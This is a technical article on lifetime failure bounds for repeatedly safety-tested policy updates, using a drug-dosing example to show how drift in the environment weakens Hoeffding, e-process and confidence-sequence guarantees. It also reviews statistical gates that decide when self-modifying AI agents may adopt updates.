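# Lifetime failure bounds for repeatedly updated policies in a changing environment

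## Repeated safety tests and the lifetime bound

In reinforcement learning and control, a policy is a rule that uses a system's observations to choose its actions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor or how much of a drug to give a patient. Many systems update their policy repeatedly as data come in, and any new policy may be worse than the one it replaces. The standard statistical safeguard is to run a safety test before each update, which the candidate policy must pass to be deployed. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, so it is not deployed unless there is enough evidence that it is safe.

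If the operator also divides an error budget δ, chosen at the start, among the tests, the probability of ever approving an unsafe policy stays below δ, however many updates there are. This guarantee is called a lifetime failure bound. Its proof assumes that users, dynamics and costs stay as they were when the data were collected, which is rarely true for a system that runs for years.

### The update loop

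Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave the loop its usual form. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and an error level δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum must be at most δ. The deployed policy produces a batch of episodes, each a complete interaction such as one patient's course of treatment. The algorithm puts a fifth of the episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set alone. If the bound meets the minimum, the candidate may be deployed. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the trusted old policy, called the baseline policy, stays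 in use.

Choosing one candidate policy on one part of the data and testing it once on the other keeps the chance of returning a bad policy to at most δ. If the search instead tested two policies on all the data, each with error level δ, either test could go wrong, so that chance could reach 2δ. A real search covers far more than two policies, which could raise it further.

Stricter safety guarantees require more data. On Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the version with the strictest bound could improve the policy using 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate policy. Versions with looser bounds, which rest on approximations, needed fewer. When Thomas and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly on that problem, it wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the allowed 5%.

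### Judging a policy on another policy's data

The candidate has never run, so the test has to estimate its cost from episodes that the baseline policy produced. Importance sampling does this by reweighting. If the baseline policy π_b chose action a_t in situation s_t at step t, and the candidate π_c would have chosen it with a different probability, the episode gets the weight

w = [π_c(a_1|s_1) / π_b(a_1|s_1)] × [π_c(a_2|s_2) / π_b(a_2|s_2)] × …

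and the estimate of the candidate's cost is w times the cost of the episode. Episodes that the candidate would have produced more often count for more, and the others for less. Say the baseline raises the dose for 20% of patients in some condition and the candidate would raise it for 40%. A patient whose dose went up gets weight 0.4/0.2 = 2, and one whose dose did not gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and the weighted average cost is right on average, provided the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate would take.

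The weights multiply across an episode, so ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give the episode a weight of 2^10 = 1,024, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already shown how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance from such data, and the update loop builds on that method.

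Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, weight each step's cost only by the decisions up to that step, and cap the cumulative weight. The cap gives the test a bounded quantity, but when a weight exceeds it, the estimated cost is too low and an unsafe candidate can look safe. They therefore assume that no weight exceeds the cap, and suggest checking that the capped weights still average 1. They also train each candidate to stay close to the baseline, which keeps the weights near 1.

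### A dosing system

As an example, the operator of a dosing system considers a new policy every month and collects 1,000 episodes a month. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1, the mean cost must not exceed 0.10, and the error budget is δ = 0.05. For simplicity, the example assumes that every episode gives an unbiased estimate, in [0,1], of the mean cost of the candidate policy being tested. Real importance weights go above 1, which widens every margin below. Estimates that range up to 5, for instance, would make the margins five times as wide. Reusing test data across updates also needs a separate correction.

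The simplest test uses Hoeffding's bound. If X_1, …, X_n are independent costs in [0,1] with the same mean μ, and X̄ is their average, then

P( μ ≥ X̄ + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ) ) ≤ α.

The true mean exceeds the observed average by a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) or more in at most a fraction α of samples. The operator approves the candidate if the observed average plus this margin is at most 0.10. For a single test with α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.039, so a candidate passes if its observed average is at most 0.061.

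### From one test to a lifetime

A guarantee for each update is much weaker than a guarantee for all of them. The founding paper wrongly bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, or 1 where kδ is larger. Thomas had already given the correct bound in the doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), noting that 100 tests at 0.05 give a bound above one, which is uninformative. At a constant 0.05, the dosing system would have a bound of 0.60 after one year.

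The repair is to give later tests smaller levels. Call update k a failure if its candidate is unsafe and the test approves it anyway. A test at level δ_k makes the probability of that event at most δ_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (this is the union bound), so

P(any failure, ever) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + …

Any levels that add up to at most δ will do. A convenient choice is δ_k = δ/(k(k+1)). Because 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K levels add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)). This total approaches δ as K grows but never exceeds it, so the operator need not know in advance how many updates there will be.

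The argument does not require the tests to be independent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applies this schedule to programs that modify themselves, spells out the requirements. The operator must freeze the candidate and fix the level before looking at the test data, and each test must be valid given everything that happened earlier. Every test uses up its level, even if it ends in refusal, and a software restart must not reset the counter to one. Tangri and Calliess add a separate term for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe to begin with; in the dosing example, we assume it was safe.

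Here is what the schedule does to the dosing system.

| Update | Level of the test | Margin from the latest 1,000 episodes | Margin from all episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 0.00032 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| 24 | 0.000083 | 0.069 | 0.014 |

At update 12, a test on one month's data approves only candidates with an observed average of 0.037 or less, while a test on the whole year's 12,000 episodes approves candidates with averages up to 0.082. Without pooling data across months, the system gets harder to improve every month, even though it has not got worse. Pooling makes improvement easier over time because the number of episodes grows faster than the logarithm of 1/δ_k.

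A lifetime guarantee is feasible because the number of episodes a test needs grows only logarithmically as its level shrinks. The level at update 12 is 78 times smaller than at update 1, but a test with the same margin needs only 2.2 times as many episodes. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) contains a similar result about when to update. Under a simplified model of how policy value evolves, stricter safety increases waiting time only logarithmically.

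The schedule still matters. Halving the level at each update, δ_k = δ/2^k, also gives levels that add up to δ. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which covers systems that regulators withdraw and certify again, states that halving "gives the strongest guarantee and starves the deployment". In the dosing system, the halving margin on one month's data is above 0.10 from update 25 onwards, so even a candidate with no observed cost would fail. Under δ/(k(k+1)), the margin would not reach that point for about 400 years. The schedule in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) decreases more slowly, dividing δ by roughly 2.11 (k+1) ln²(k+1). Its level is slightly lower than δ/(k(k+1)) at update 12 and about twice as high at update 100.

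Even a schedule that lowers the level slowly makes real improvements harder to accept when the sample size cannot grow. In a simulation with at most 512 observations per test, Wu and colleagues calculated that their test had a 28.7% chance of accepting a modest real improvement at a level of 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the level the schedule assigns to the tenth test. No test at that level could have had more than a 14.6% chance with so few observations.

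Tangri and Calliess recover some of this loss. When a candidate passes, the level of its test carries over to the next test, and when a candidate fails, the next candidate may use the same episodes. On three simulated control tasks with 20 random seeds each, the method stayed within its lifetime limit and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. The 2015 loop was also safe, but its policy barely changed. A method that learned directly in the production environment earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

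The limit of 0.10 in the dosing example never changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer who keeps submitting slightly worse versions of a diagnostic program. One approval rule compared each version only with its predecessor and tolerated small losses. Under that rule, sensitivity and specificity both ended well below where they began, a decline that drug regulators call bio-creep. A fixed limit rules this out, because the result must still be below 0.10 after ten small changes for the worse.

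### Evidence that builds up over time

Hoeffding's bound holds for a sample size that the operator fixed beforehand. An operator who recomputes it every evening and approves the candidate on the first good evening is running many tests on the allowance of one. E-processes allow this kind of looking. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever one stops. For the dosing system, set E_0 = 1 and

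E_n = E_{n−1} × (1 + b(0.10 − X_n)),

where b is a number between 0 and 1/0.9 that the operator picks before seeing X_n. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such formulas as betting. A gambler starts with one coin and bets, episode after episode, that the cost will come in below 0.10. If the candidate is unsafe, its mean cost is above 0.10, the game is stacked against the gambler, and no way of choosing b gives an expected profit. Great wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate is safe. Ville's inequality turns this into a test:

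P( E_n ≥ 1/α for some n ) ≤ α.

A gambler in an unfavourable game has at most a one-in-40 chance of multiplying the stake by 40, however long the game lasts. So the operator can check E_n after every episode and approve the candidate as soon as E_n reaches 1/δ_k, which is 40 at update 1 and 3,120 at update 12. The union bound applies as before.

This test also needs fewer episodes than Hoeffding's, because rare costs vary little and Hoeffding's bound doesn't account for that. Suppose each episode costs either 0 or 1 and the candidate's true mean is 0.05. With the best fixed b, the wealth reaches 3,120 after roughly 480 episodes, whereas Hoeffding's margin takes about 1,600 to shrink to 0.05. But a candidate at 0.08, which is only narrowly safe, still needs around 3,400 episodes at update 12, more than three months' worth, so the better test reduces the need for old data but doesn't remove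 it.

Evidence can also be combined across batches. Ramdas and colleagues state that if each batch's measure of evidence has expected value at most 1 given the batches before it, the product of these measures also has expected value at most 1. A candidate that falls short in March can therefore stay under test, and its March evidence can be multiplied by its April evidence.

The same mathematics yields confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) reports that allowing unlimited looks at the data less than doubles the usual interval width. At level 0.025, one of the paper's formulas, rescaled to costs in [0,1], gives a half-width of 0.068 after 1,000 episodes, compared with 0.047 for a two-sided Hoeffding interval that allows a single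 look.

None of this covers a candidate whose design depends on the test data. The original algorithm emptied its test set after every accepted policy. Thomas and colleagues recommended a variant that keeps the old test episodes, so that the test set grows with every round. But those episodes helped decide which policy ran next, and so which data shaped later candidates, so the estimates on them are no longer strictly unbiased. They judged the bias small relative to the slack in their bound. That is a reasonable assumption in practice, but the proof no longer applies after the first policy change. Tangri and Calliess preserve the proof by discarding the test episodes at each approval, which loses much of the pooling that the last column of the table depends on.

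### Where the fixed environment enters

Thomas and colleagues wrote that their guarantees are only approximate if the problem's transitions, rewards and starting conditions are not fixed, and noted that advertisers commonly retrain every day because these can change. Eleven years later, Tangri and Calliess list the assumption of fixed production dynamics among their method's limitations and leave changing dynamics to future work. The guarantees rely on this assumption at three separate steps.

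Pooling old data is the most visible of these problems. Suppose a candidate's cost is 0.06 for eleven months and 0.12 in the twelfth, because the patients have changed. The average over the year is 0.065. Adding the pooled margin of 0.018 gives 0.083, so the candidate passes comfortably in a month when its cost is over the limit. More data would make this worse, because the margin would shrink while the average still understated the current cost. Restricting the test to recent data removes some of this error but brings back the wide margins in the table's third column.

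Carrying evidence forward fails in a way that is harder to notice. The e-process still validly tests the hypothesis that the cost was above 0.10 in every month so far. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the cost was at or below 0.10 in at least one month, which may have been last spring. Confidence sequences have a similar limitation. Howard and colleagues do not require a common mean, but when the mean varies, their intervals cover the average of the means so far. Whether that average is the right quantity to control depends on what counts as a failure when the environment changes.

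The third step treats an approved policy as safe from then on, an error that better testing cannot correct. The union bound has a term for each approval but none for the months that follow, because in a fixed environment a safe policy stays safe. Suppose the operator correctly approves a policy with a cost of 0.06, and the cost then rises by 0.005 a month. In the ninth month it exceeds the limit, and patients are receiving an unsafe policy even though every test result was correct.

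Feng and colleagues sort the possible changes by severity. If the population shifts but the ranking of acceptable and unacceptable updates stays the same, other ways of combining the data can restore control of the error rate. If the ranking keeps changing, they consider control extremely difficult because past data no longer carry information about the future. Even the definition of an error becomes doubtful, since an approval that looks bad one month may look very good the next. They advise checking that the ranking is reasonably constant before relying on the guarantee.

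## What counts as a failure once the environment moves

If an approval can look bad one month and good the next, a failure bound has to fix the time at which the policy must be safe. A fixed environment spares the operator that choice, because each policy has a single expected cost. When costs can move, write μ_i for a policy's expected cost in episode i, given everything that happened before it. The operator of the dosing system, whose limit is 0.10, could then make any of four promises about a candidate that passes its test after n episodes:

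- Past average: the mean of μ_1, …, μ_n, over the episodes in the test data, was at most 0.10.
- Safety at approval: the expected cost for the next patient, μ_{n+1}, is at most 0.10.
- Safety in service: the mean of μ_i from approval until the next policy takes over is at most 0.10.
- Safety at every moment: μ_i is at most 0.10 in every episode, for whichever policy is in use, including the baseline.

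These promises are equivalent in a fixed environment with a safe baseline, but they differ as soon as costs change. In the table below, the baseline has a cost of 0.08 in every row except the last.

| What happens | Past average | At approval | In service | Every moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's cost stays at 0.06 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Its cost is 0.02 for 900 episodes, then 0.20; it passes after episode 950 | kept (0.029) | broken | broken | broken |
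| Its cost is 0.06 until approval, then rises by 0.005 a month for 12 months of service | kept | kept | kept (0.0925) | broken from month 9 |
| Its cost is 0.12 for 11 months and 0.06 from the 12th; it is up for approval after month 12 | broken (0.115) | kept | kept | kept |
| No candidate passes, and the baseline's cost rises to 0.12 | no approval | no approval | no approval | broken |

The fourth row shows that a test of the past average can be stricter than a test of safety at approval, since it would hold back a candidate that has become safe and better than the baseline. In the third row, the disagreement is about values rather than statistics. An advertiser would probably be content with a yearly mean of 0.0925, but a hospital has patients in months 9 to 12 whose risk is over the limit, and the low risk of earlier patients does not help them.

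### Unsafe without an update

An approved policy's cost can rise just because the mix of patients changes. Suppose the dosing policy has a cost of 0.05 for low-risk patients and 0.25 for high-risk ones. With 10% high-risk patients, its mean cost is 0.07. If the clinic starts taking referrals and the high-risk share grows to 30%, the mean cost rises to 0.11, even though the policy treats each type of patient as well as before.

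*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound on this effect. The paper studies AI agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Performance is scored between 0 and 1. Between two steps, any given agent's expected score can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the clinic that distance is 0.20, but the mean cost moved by only 0.04 because the two types of patient differ in cost by 0.20. The proof covers this case, since it limits the change to the distance times the spread of the scores.

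Their theorem for a whole run states that, with high probability, the final agent's score on the final tasks is at least the first agent's score on the first tasks, plus the guaranteed gains of all adopted updates, minus the drift of every step, including steps without an adoption. For example, over twelve monthly steps with a drift of 0.01 each, four updates with a certified gain of 0.03 each guarantee only that the final score is no lower than the first. This is a worst case because it treats all drift as harmful, while real changes sometimes make the tasks easier. A separate theorem covers evaluation tasks that differ from the tasks in deployment at the same moment. That gap counts twice per step, once for the old agent and once for its successor.

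The same arithmetic applies to the baseline, which the operator came to trust on an earlier population. The extra term that Tangri and Calliess add to the lifetime bound covers only the chance that the baseline was unsafe on the first day. A gate that rejects every candidate has a lifetime failure probability of zero, but it can still leave patients on a policy that exceeds the limit. If "no solution found" is to be a safe answer, the operator needs separate evidence about the baseline. That evidence is easy to get because the baseline generates the data, so evaluating it needs no importance weights.

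### What a confidence sequence covers when the mean moves

The intervals of Howard and colleagues stay correct under drift, and the reason is a piece of algebra. Whatever μ_i is, the difference X_i − μ_i between an observed cost and its expected value is zero on average, given the past. The sum of these differences is therefore a fair game, and

(X_1 − μ_1) + … + (X_n − μ_n) = n × (X̄_n − μ̄_n),

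where X̄_n is the observed average and μ̄_n the average of the means so far. The individual means have dropped out. Any bound on how far a fair game can wander is therefore a bound on the distance between X̄_n and μ̄_n, and drift cannot break it.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to policies that have never run. In a contextual bandit, each patient or visitor gets a single decision. The paper's confidence sequence covers the running average of the candidate policy's value at all times at once, however that value changes. It doesn't need a known cap on the importance weights, because its width depends on the variance in the data rather than on the largest possible weight.

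They also simulate a true value that changes abruptly at observation 1,000. An interval whose proof assumes a constant value, built by multiplying betting factors as an e-process does, is narrow and correct until the change and then fails to cover the running average. The interval built for a changing value still covers it.

The remaining condition is that the decisions earlier patients received must not affect later patients or their responses. Patients and responses may otherwise follow any pattern over time, even a strongly dependent one. If the condition fails, the interval still covers a well-defined average, but that average no longer measures what would have happened if the candidate had been running all along.

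An interval that covers the past average is little help after the cost jumps. In the second row of the table, 900 episodes at a cost of 0.02 are followed by episodes at 0.20. The running average stays below the limit of 0.10 for another 720 episodes, about three weeks at 1,000 episodes a month, and an interval that covers it is correct throughout. During that time the policy harms about 144 patients, twice the 72 that a policy at the limit would harm.

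In practice a test adds a margin to the average, which offers some protection while data are scarce. At the confidence level for update 12, Hoeffding's bound on those 900 episodes plus the new ones would exceed the limit after about 90 bad episodes. With a history of 12,000 good episodes instead, the margin is small and the average moves slowly, so the test would keep passing the policy for roughly 6,800 bad episodes, or nearly seven months.

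Some intervals give early observations even more weight. In *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) show that when the mean drifts, one of their intervals covers a weighted average of the past means. They recommend weights that shrink like 1/√i for the i-th observation, because these make the interval narrow when the mean is constant. The 100th observation therefore counts a tenth as much as the first. With these weights, the average in the example would stay below 0.10 for about 1,950 bad episodes instead of 720.

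The common practice of intersecting the intervals in a confidence sequence causes a related problem. If the mean is constant, all the intervals contain it at once with high probability, so the operator can keep the tightest limits seen so far without losing validity. Wang and Ramdas point out that this does not hold when the mean drifts. An operator who intersects the intervals anyway keeps the lowest upper bound from the good months for as long as the system runs. The intersection can also turn out empty. In a fixed environment the probability of this is below the error level, so an empty intersection is a sign that the mean has moved, and change detectors rely on this kind of signal.

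### Safe before, unsafe now

The null hypothesis of a product e-process is "unsafe at every past time", and the hypothesis of Wang and Ramdas's one-sided test has the same form. A candidate that was safe last month and is unsafe now does not satisfy this hypothesis, so the bound on false approvals does not cover it.

The dosing system shows how long the old evidence lasts. After each episode, we multiply the evidence by 1 + (0.10 − X), where X is 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise. An episode without harm multiplies it by 1.10, and one with harm multiplies it by 0.10, which cancels the gain from about 24 harmless episodes. On the log scale, these steps are +0.095 and −2.303. At a harm rate of 2%, the log evidence grows by 0.047 per episode on average and reaches about 42.6 after 900 episodes. Approval at update 12 requires evidence of 3,120, or 8.05 on the log scale.

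Now the harm rate jumps to 20%. The log evidence falls by 0.384 per episode, so it takes about 90 episodes to drop from 42.6 to 8.05. For nearly three days, a candidate with twice the permitted harm rate still passes the test, and it would harm about 18 patients. A longer record lengthens the delay. After 12,000 good episodes the log evidence is about 568, and it takes some 1,460 episodes at the 20% harm rate, or six weeks, to fall to 8.05.

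Even these figures are for an operator who looks only at the current value of the evidence. Under Ville's inequality, the operator may approve the candidate if the evidence has ever reached the threshold, which in this example happened after about 170 episodes. The operator could therefore approve the candidate at any later date, however many patients it would harm by then.

The evidence starts to fall long before the running average reaches 0.10 because the bet in this example is large. With these factors, the evidence grows only while the harm rate is below about 4%. If the size of the bet stays constant, a crossing does support a claim about the average. The chance that the evidence reaches 1/α while the running average is above the limit is still at most α, because for a given average, the product of the factors' means is largest when the means are equal. Tuned tests change the bet as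 data come in, usually towards smaller bets. They can then bet heavily in good months and lightly in bad ones, so a crossing supports only the claim that the harm rate was within the limit at some time.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues draw the same distinction for comparisons between two policies. Their strong null hypothesis is that the new policy was never better at any time, and their weak null is that its running average was never ahead. They build an e-process for the weak null because rejecting it supports the more useful claim. In their illustration, the new policy is ahead at several moments before observation 2,037, but its running average moves ahead only then, and the test rejects shortly afterwards. A few lucky weeks are not enough for rejection, but a policy that led for 2,000 observations and has trailed since can stay ahead on average for a long time.

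### What the gates for self-modifying agents assume

Recent work on AI agents that modify themselves explicitly assumes a fixed environment. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has found a formal proof that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test of the candidate against the current version. They measure progress by U, the expected score on one fixed distribution of evaluation tasks, and define a false commitment as adopting a candidate that does not raise U.

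Wu and colleagues prove two results, which drift affects differently. The trajectory theorem bounds the probability of ever making a false commitment. A version of it can hold under drift. If every test uses fresh tasks from the current month, each approval is correct for that month with the stated probability, and the union bound still adds up the error probabilities. The corollary adds that if U is the same throughout and only accepted candidates change the system, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's U never falls. Drift breaks this conclusion because the score of an unchanged system can drop between two tests, as happened with the clinic's policy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the score or the evaluation distribution puts the premises in question, and that dividing time into epochs with separate budgets does not by itself solve distribution shift.

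The environment was fixed in all the experiments. In one, a program chooses settings for numerical integration on 36 fixed functions, over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. At the looser of two accuracy requirements, a gate that relied on a quick screening adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine adopted none and solved slightly more tasks at the end (77.7% against 75.8%), but used about nine times as many evaluations. A plain test at 0.05 per update also made no errors, so this experiment is no evidence that the lifetime budget itself helps. In another experiment, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted an image classifier that was 11.9 percentage points better than its predecessor, then refused a successor whose apparent gain of 0.4 points vanished on new samples. Both tests sampled from the same pool of 49,968 images.

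The lifetime bound is also hard to meet when test data are limited. TRUST, from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), is an attempt to relax it by controlling the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than their predecessor by at least a tolerance ε. Each candidate is tested with a sequential e-value test on paired scores. If R updates have passed so far, a test at level α uses only α/(R + 1) of the error budget, because one more error changes the share less when more updates have been accepted. After four acceptances, a test at 0.05 uses 0.01. A language model reads the history and decides how much of the remaining budget to allocate to each candidate. Its mistakes don't affect the guarantee because the level is fixed before the test data arrive.

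TRUST also reuses one pool of validation tasks in every round. Later candidates benefit from feedback on those tasks, so they can look better than they are. To correct for this, the test sets a higher bar for a task that may have come up before. The size of the correction depends on an assumption, and Gao and colleagues give no method for finding its exact value from data.

The TRUST experiments used two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models, 30 rounds and five random seeds per setting. The budget was 0.30 and the tolerance was 10 percentage points. A greedy gate accepts any candidate with a higher validation score. Averaged over the six settings, 45.59% of the updates it accepted failed to improve the agent, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST had the highest final gain, 24.84 points, about one point more than the greedy gate. The two differed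 more clearly in their largest fall from an earlier peak, which was 4.963 points for the greedy gate and 0.047 for TRUST. Of two gates with lifetime budgets in the style of the Statistical Gödel Machine, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates across all its runs.

These results are good evidence about noise and overfitting, the two ways a greedy gate goes wrong on a fixed benchmark, but they provide no evidence about drift. Gao and colleagues define an agent's score on a single task distribution, draw the validation and test tasks from the same benchmarks, and never change the mix of tasks between rounds. Under drift, the shared pool would become a liability because it would no longer resemble the tasks that users bring. The correction for reuse would not fix this, since it deals with candidates that have adapted to the pool. The tolerance also leaves room for the bio-creep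 that Feng and colleagues simulated, and a changing environment would make that decline harder to notice.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes one gate that reacts to drift. The gate runs the candidate and the current version on the same tasks at the same time, with matched random seeds, so a change that makes the tasks harder for both versions by the same amount cancels out of the comparison. When a trend test finds that the current version's score is moving, the gate widens its margin by the half-width of one interval. Sengupta calls the widening a conservative heuristic and leaves open whether the lifetime bound still holds when the agent's own edits shift the tasks. The live software-engineering runs did not use this gate because it took too long.

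Pairing helps decide whether to switch, but it cannot show whether either version is within an absolute limit. If the clinic's new referrals raise the baseline's cost from 0.08 to 0.13 and the candidate's from 0.06 to 0.11, the comparison still favours the candidate by 0.02, but both policies are now unsafe.

Sengupta also notes that, for all these gates, a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its assumptions fail, even though the certificate is void. Many approved policies will still work well after their users change, but the operator can no longer justify putting a number on the risk.

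### Why past data cannot settle the present

A better test cannot restore that number by itself. Suppose the candidate's cost is 0.02 forever in one world, while in another it is 0.02 for 900 episodes and 0.20 from episode 901 onwards. An operator who has to decide after episode 900 sees data with the same distribution in both worlds, so any test approves the candidate with the same probability in both. A useful test approves the candidate in the first world with high probability, say 0.9. It then also has a 0.9 probability of approving the candidate in the second world, where the policy is unsafe for the next patient. To keep that probability at 0.05, the test would have to reject the safe candidate in the first world 95% of the time.

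More data do not help, since the two worlds can agree for 900,000 episodes as easily as for 900. The argument does not apply to the past average, because that average does not include episode 901. Claims of safety at approval, in service or at every moment do cover episode 901, so a test can support them only with an assumption that rules out the second world or makes it improbable. The most direct such assumption is a limit on how much a policy's cost can change in a month.

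## Limits on change and the margin they cost

The two-world argument applies to every test that uses only the data up to today, including tests that monitor the data continuously or use random numbers. If the failure probability must be at most δ in both worlds, the test can approve the safe candidate in the stable world with probability at most δ. An operator could match this limit by ignoring the data and approving candidates at random with probability δ.

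The two worlds can differ slightly even before the decision. Suppose the cost jumps from 0.02 to 0.20 one patient before the decision instead of right after it. This changes any test's approval probability by at most 0.18, the difference between the two costs. A test that approves the candidate with probability 0.9 in the stable world therefore approves it with probability at least 0.72 in the other.

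Guaranteeing safety at every moment is harder still, because the jump could come in any month. By the same argument, the probability that a new policy is in use in any given month can be at most δ. Keeping the baseline doesn't guarantee safety either, because its cost can jump too. If change can be arbitrary, then, no rule can guarantee safety at every moment. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) likewise notes that under arbitrary change, a policy's future performance could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, whatever the past data.

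An operator who wants to update at all has to assume some limit on change, and past data cannot fully verify it. If no policy's cost moved by more than 0.005 a month over ten years, the records would be the same whether or not a larger move followed next month. Past changes are also hard to measure. With 1,000 episodes a month and a constant cost of 0.08, chance alone gives the difference between two consecutive monthly averages a standard deviation of about 0.012, more than twice that limit. Records can show that a limit was too low, but justifying it for next year requires knowledge of what causes the change, such as how fast a battery wears out or whether the clinic plans to admit other kinds of patients.

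### Four assumptions about change

| Assumption | Plausible case | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change: a policy's expected cost moves by at most Δ a month | The clinic's patients slowly grow older | The clinic starts taking referrals, and the mean cost rises by 0.04 at once |
| Smooth trend: the cost follows a curve of a known type | A robot's controller gets worse as friction in its motors grows | An accident damages the robot, or an engineer upgrades its sensors |
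| Stable regimes: the cost is constant between abrupt changes | A hospital switches to a new blood test and then keeps it for years | Patients also build up tolerance to the drug between switches |
| Recurring regimes: the environment returns to conditions it has been in before | Shoppers' interests follow the seasons | A new product changes what shoppers want in every season |

Only the assumptions of bounded change and smooth trends rule out a sudden jump tomorrow, so only they can directly support a claim about next month. Under bounded change, the operator adds a margin for the worst drift the limit allows. Under a smooth trend, the operator can extrapolate, which needs a smaller margin if the curve is right but can give badly wrong results if it is not.

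Chandak and colleagues forecast a candidate policy's performance by assuming that it follows a smooth trend. In their model, a policy's performance in episode i is a weighted sum of fixed functions of i, such as sine and cosine waves, plus independent noise with mean zero. With a single constant function, the model reduces to a fixed environment. The weights may differ between policies, but the list of functions stays the same however long the system runs, so the trend needs a lasting structure, such as a repeating cycle. They note that practitioners can check the model's fit on past data before using the method, though this cannot rule out a later break in the trend. They also exclude changes caused by the system's own past actions.

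The two-worlds argument still applies when the environment is stable between switches, because the next switch may come tomorrow. Assuming such stability lets the operator use all data since the last switch at full weight, but it leaves patients unprotected between a switch and its discovery. Also assuming a cap on how often switches occur helps only in the short run. If the chance of a switch is at most 1% a month, the bound on the probability of failure for next month's patients rises by 0.01. Over five years, the chance of at least one switch can reach 0.45, far above a lifetime failure limit of 0.05.

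When regimes recur, old data becomes useful again, since last winter's episodes are a better guide to this winter than the summer's are. The operator still has to know which regime is coming. For seasons, the calendar is enough. When there is no way to tell in advance, the candidate has to pass in every regime that could come next.

### Small changes and long episodes

An operator may know more about how the environment changes than about how a policy's cost changes. A doctor might say, for instance, that patients' responses to a given dose shift only slightly from month to month. Chandak and colleagues prove a theorem that converts such a limit into a limit on performance. They describe each episode by a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state, and the reward, for every state and action. Rewards lie between −R and R, and a reward t steps ahead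 counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Suppose that from one episode to the next, for every state and action,

- the probabilities of the next states change by at most ε_P, adding up the absolute changes, and
- the expected reward changes by at most ε_R.

Then the performance of any policy m episodes from now differs from its performance today by at most m × L, where

L = γR/(1−γ)² × ε_P + 1/(1−γ) × ε_R.

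A quantity is Lipschitz if it cannot change faster than a fixed rate, L. The proof adds up the differences between neighbouring episodes and splits each difference into the effects of changed rewards and changed transitions. Changed rewards contribute up to ε_R per step, and discounting gives an episode an effective length of about 1/(1−γ) steps. Changed transitions alter which states the policy visits. The distribution of visited states moves by at most γε_P/(1−γ), each state can contribute up to R, and summing over the steps multiplies this by another 1/(1−γ).

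The bound L is very large for long episodes because it divides by (1 − γ)². For example, with γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, a transition change of ε_P = 0.001, and no change in the rewards, L = 0.99 / 0.0001 × 0.001 = 9.9. Performance ranges from −100 to 100, so the bound allows a policy's value to change by about a twentieth of that range per episode. After 21 episodes, the total change allowed exceeds the full range, so the bound no longer rules out any value.

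The worst case is plausible. A machine that earns 1 at every step and never breaks has a value of 100. Suppose that in the next episode it has a probability of 0.0005 at each step of breaking permanently, after which it loses 1 at every step. The total change in the transition probabilities is 0.001, and the machine's value falls by 9.4 to 90.6, a drop close to the bound. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but it uses γ = 0, where the transition term disappears and only the change in reward matters.

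They conclude that limits on changes in transitions and rewards still allow large swings in performance, unless the changes are so small that the environment is practically fixed. They therefore assume that performance itself changes smoothly. The drawback is that this assumption has to hold for every policy the operator might test, including policies that nobody has ever run.

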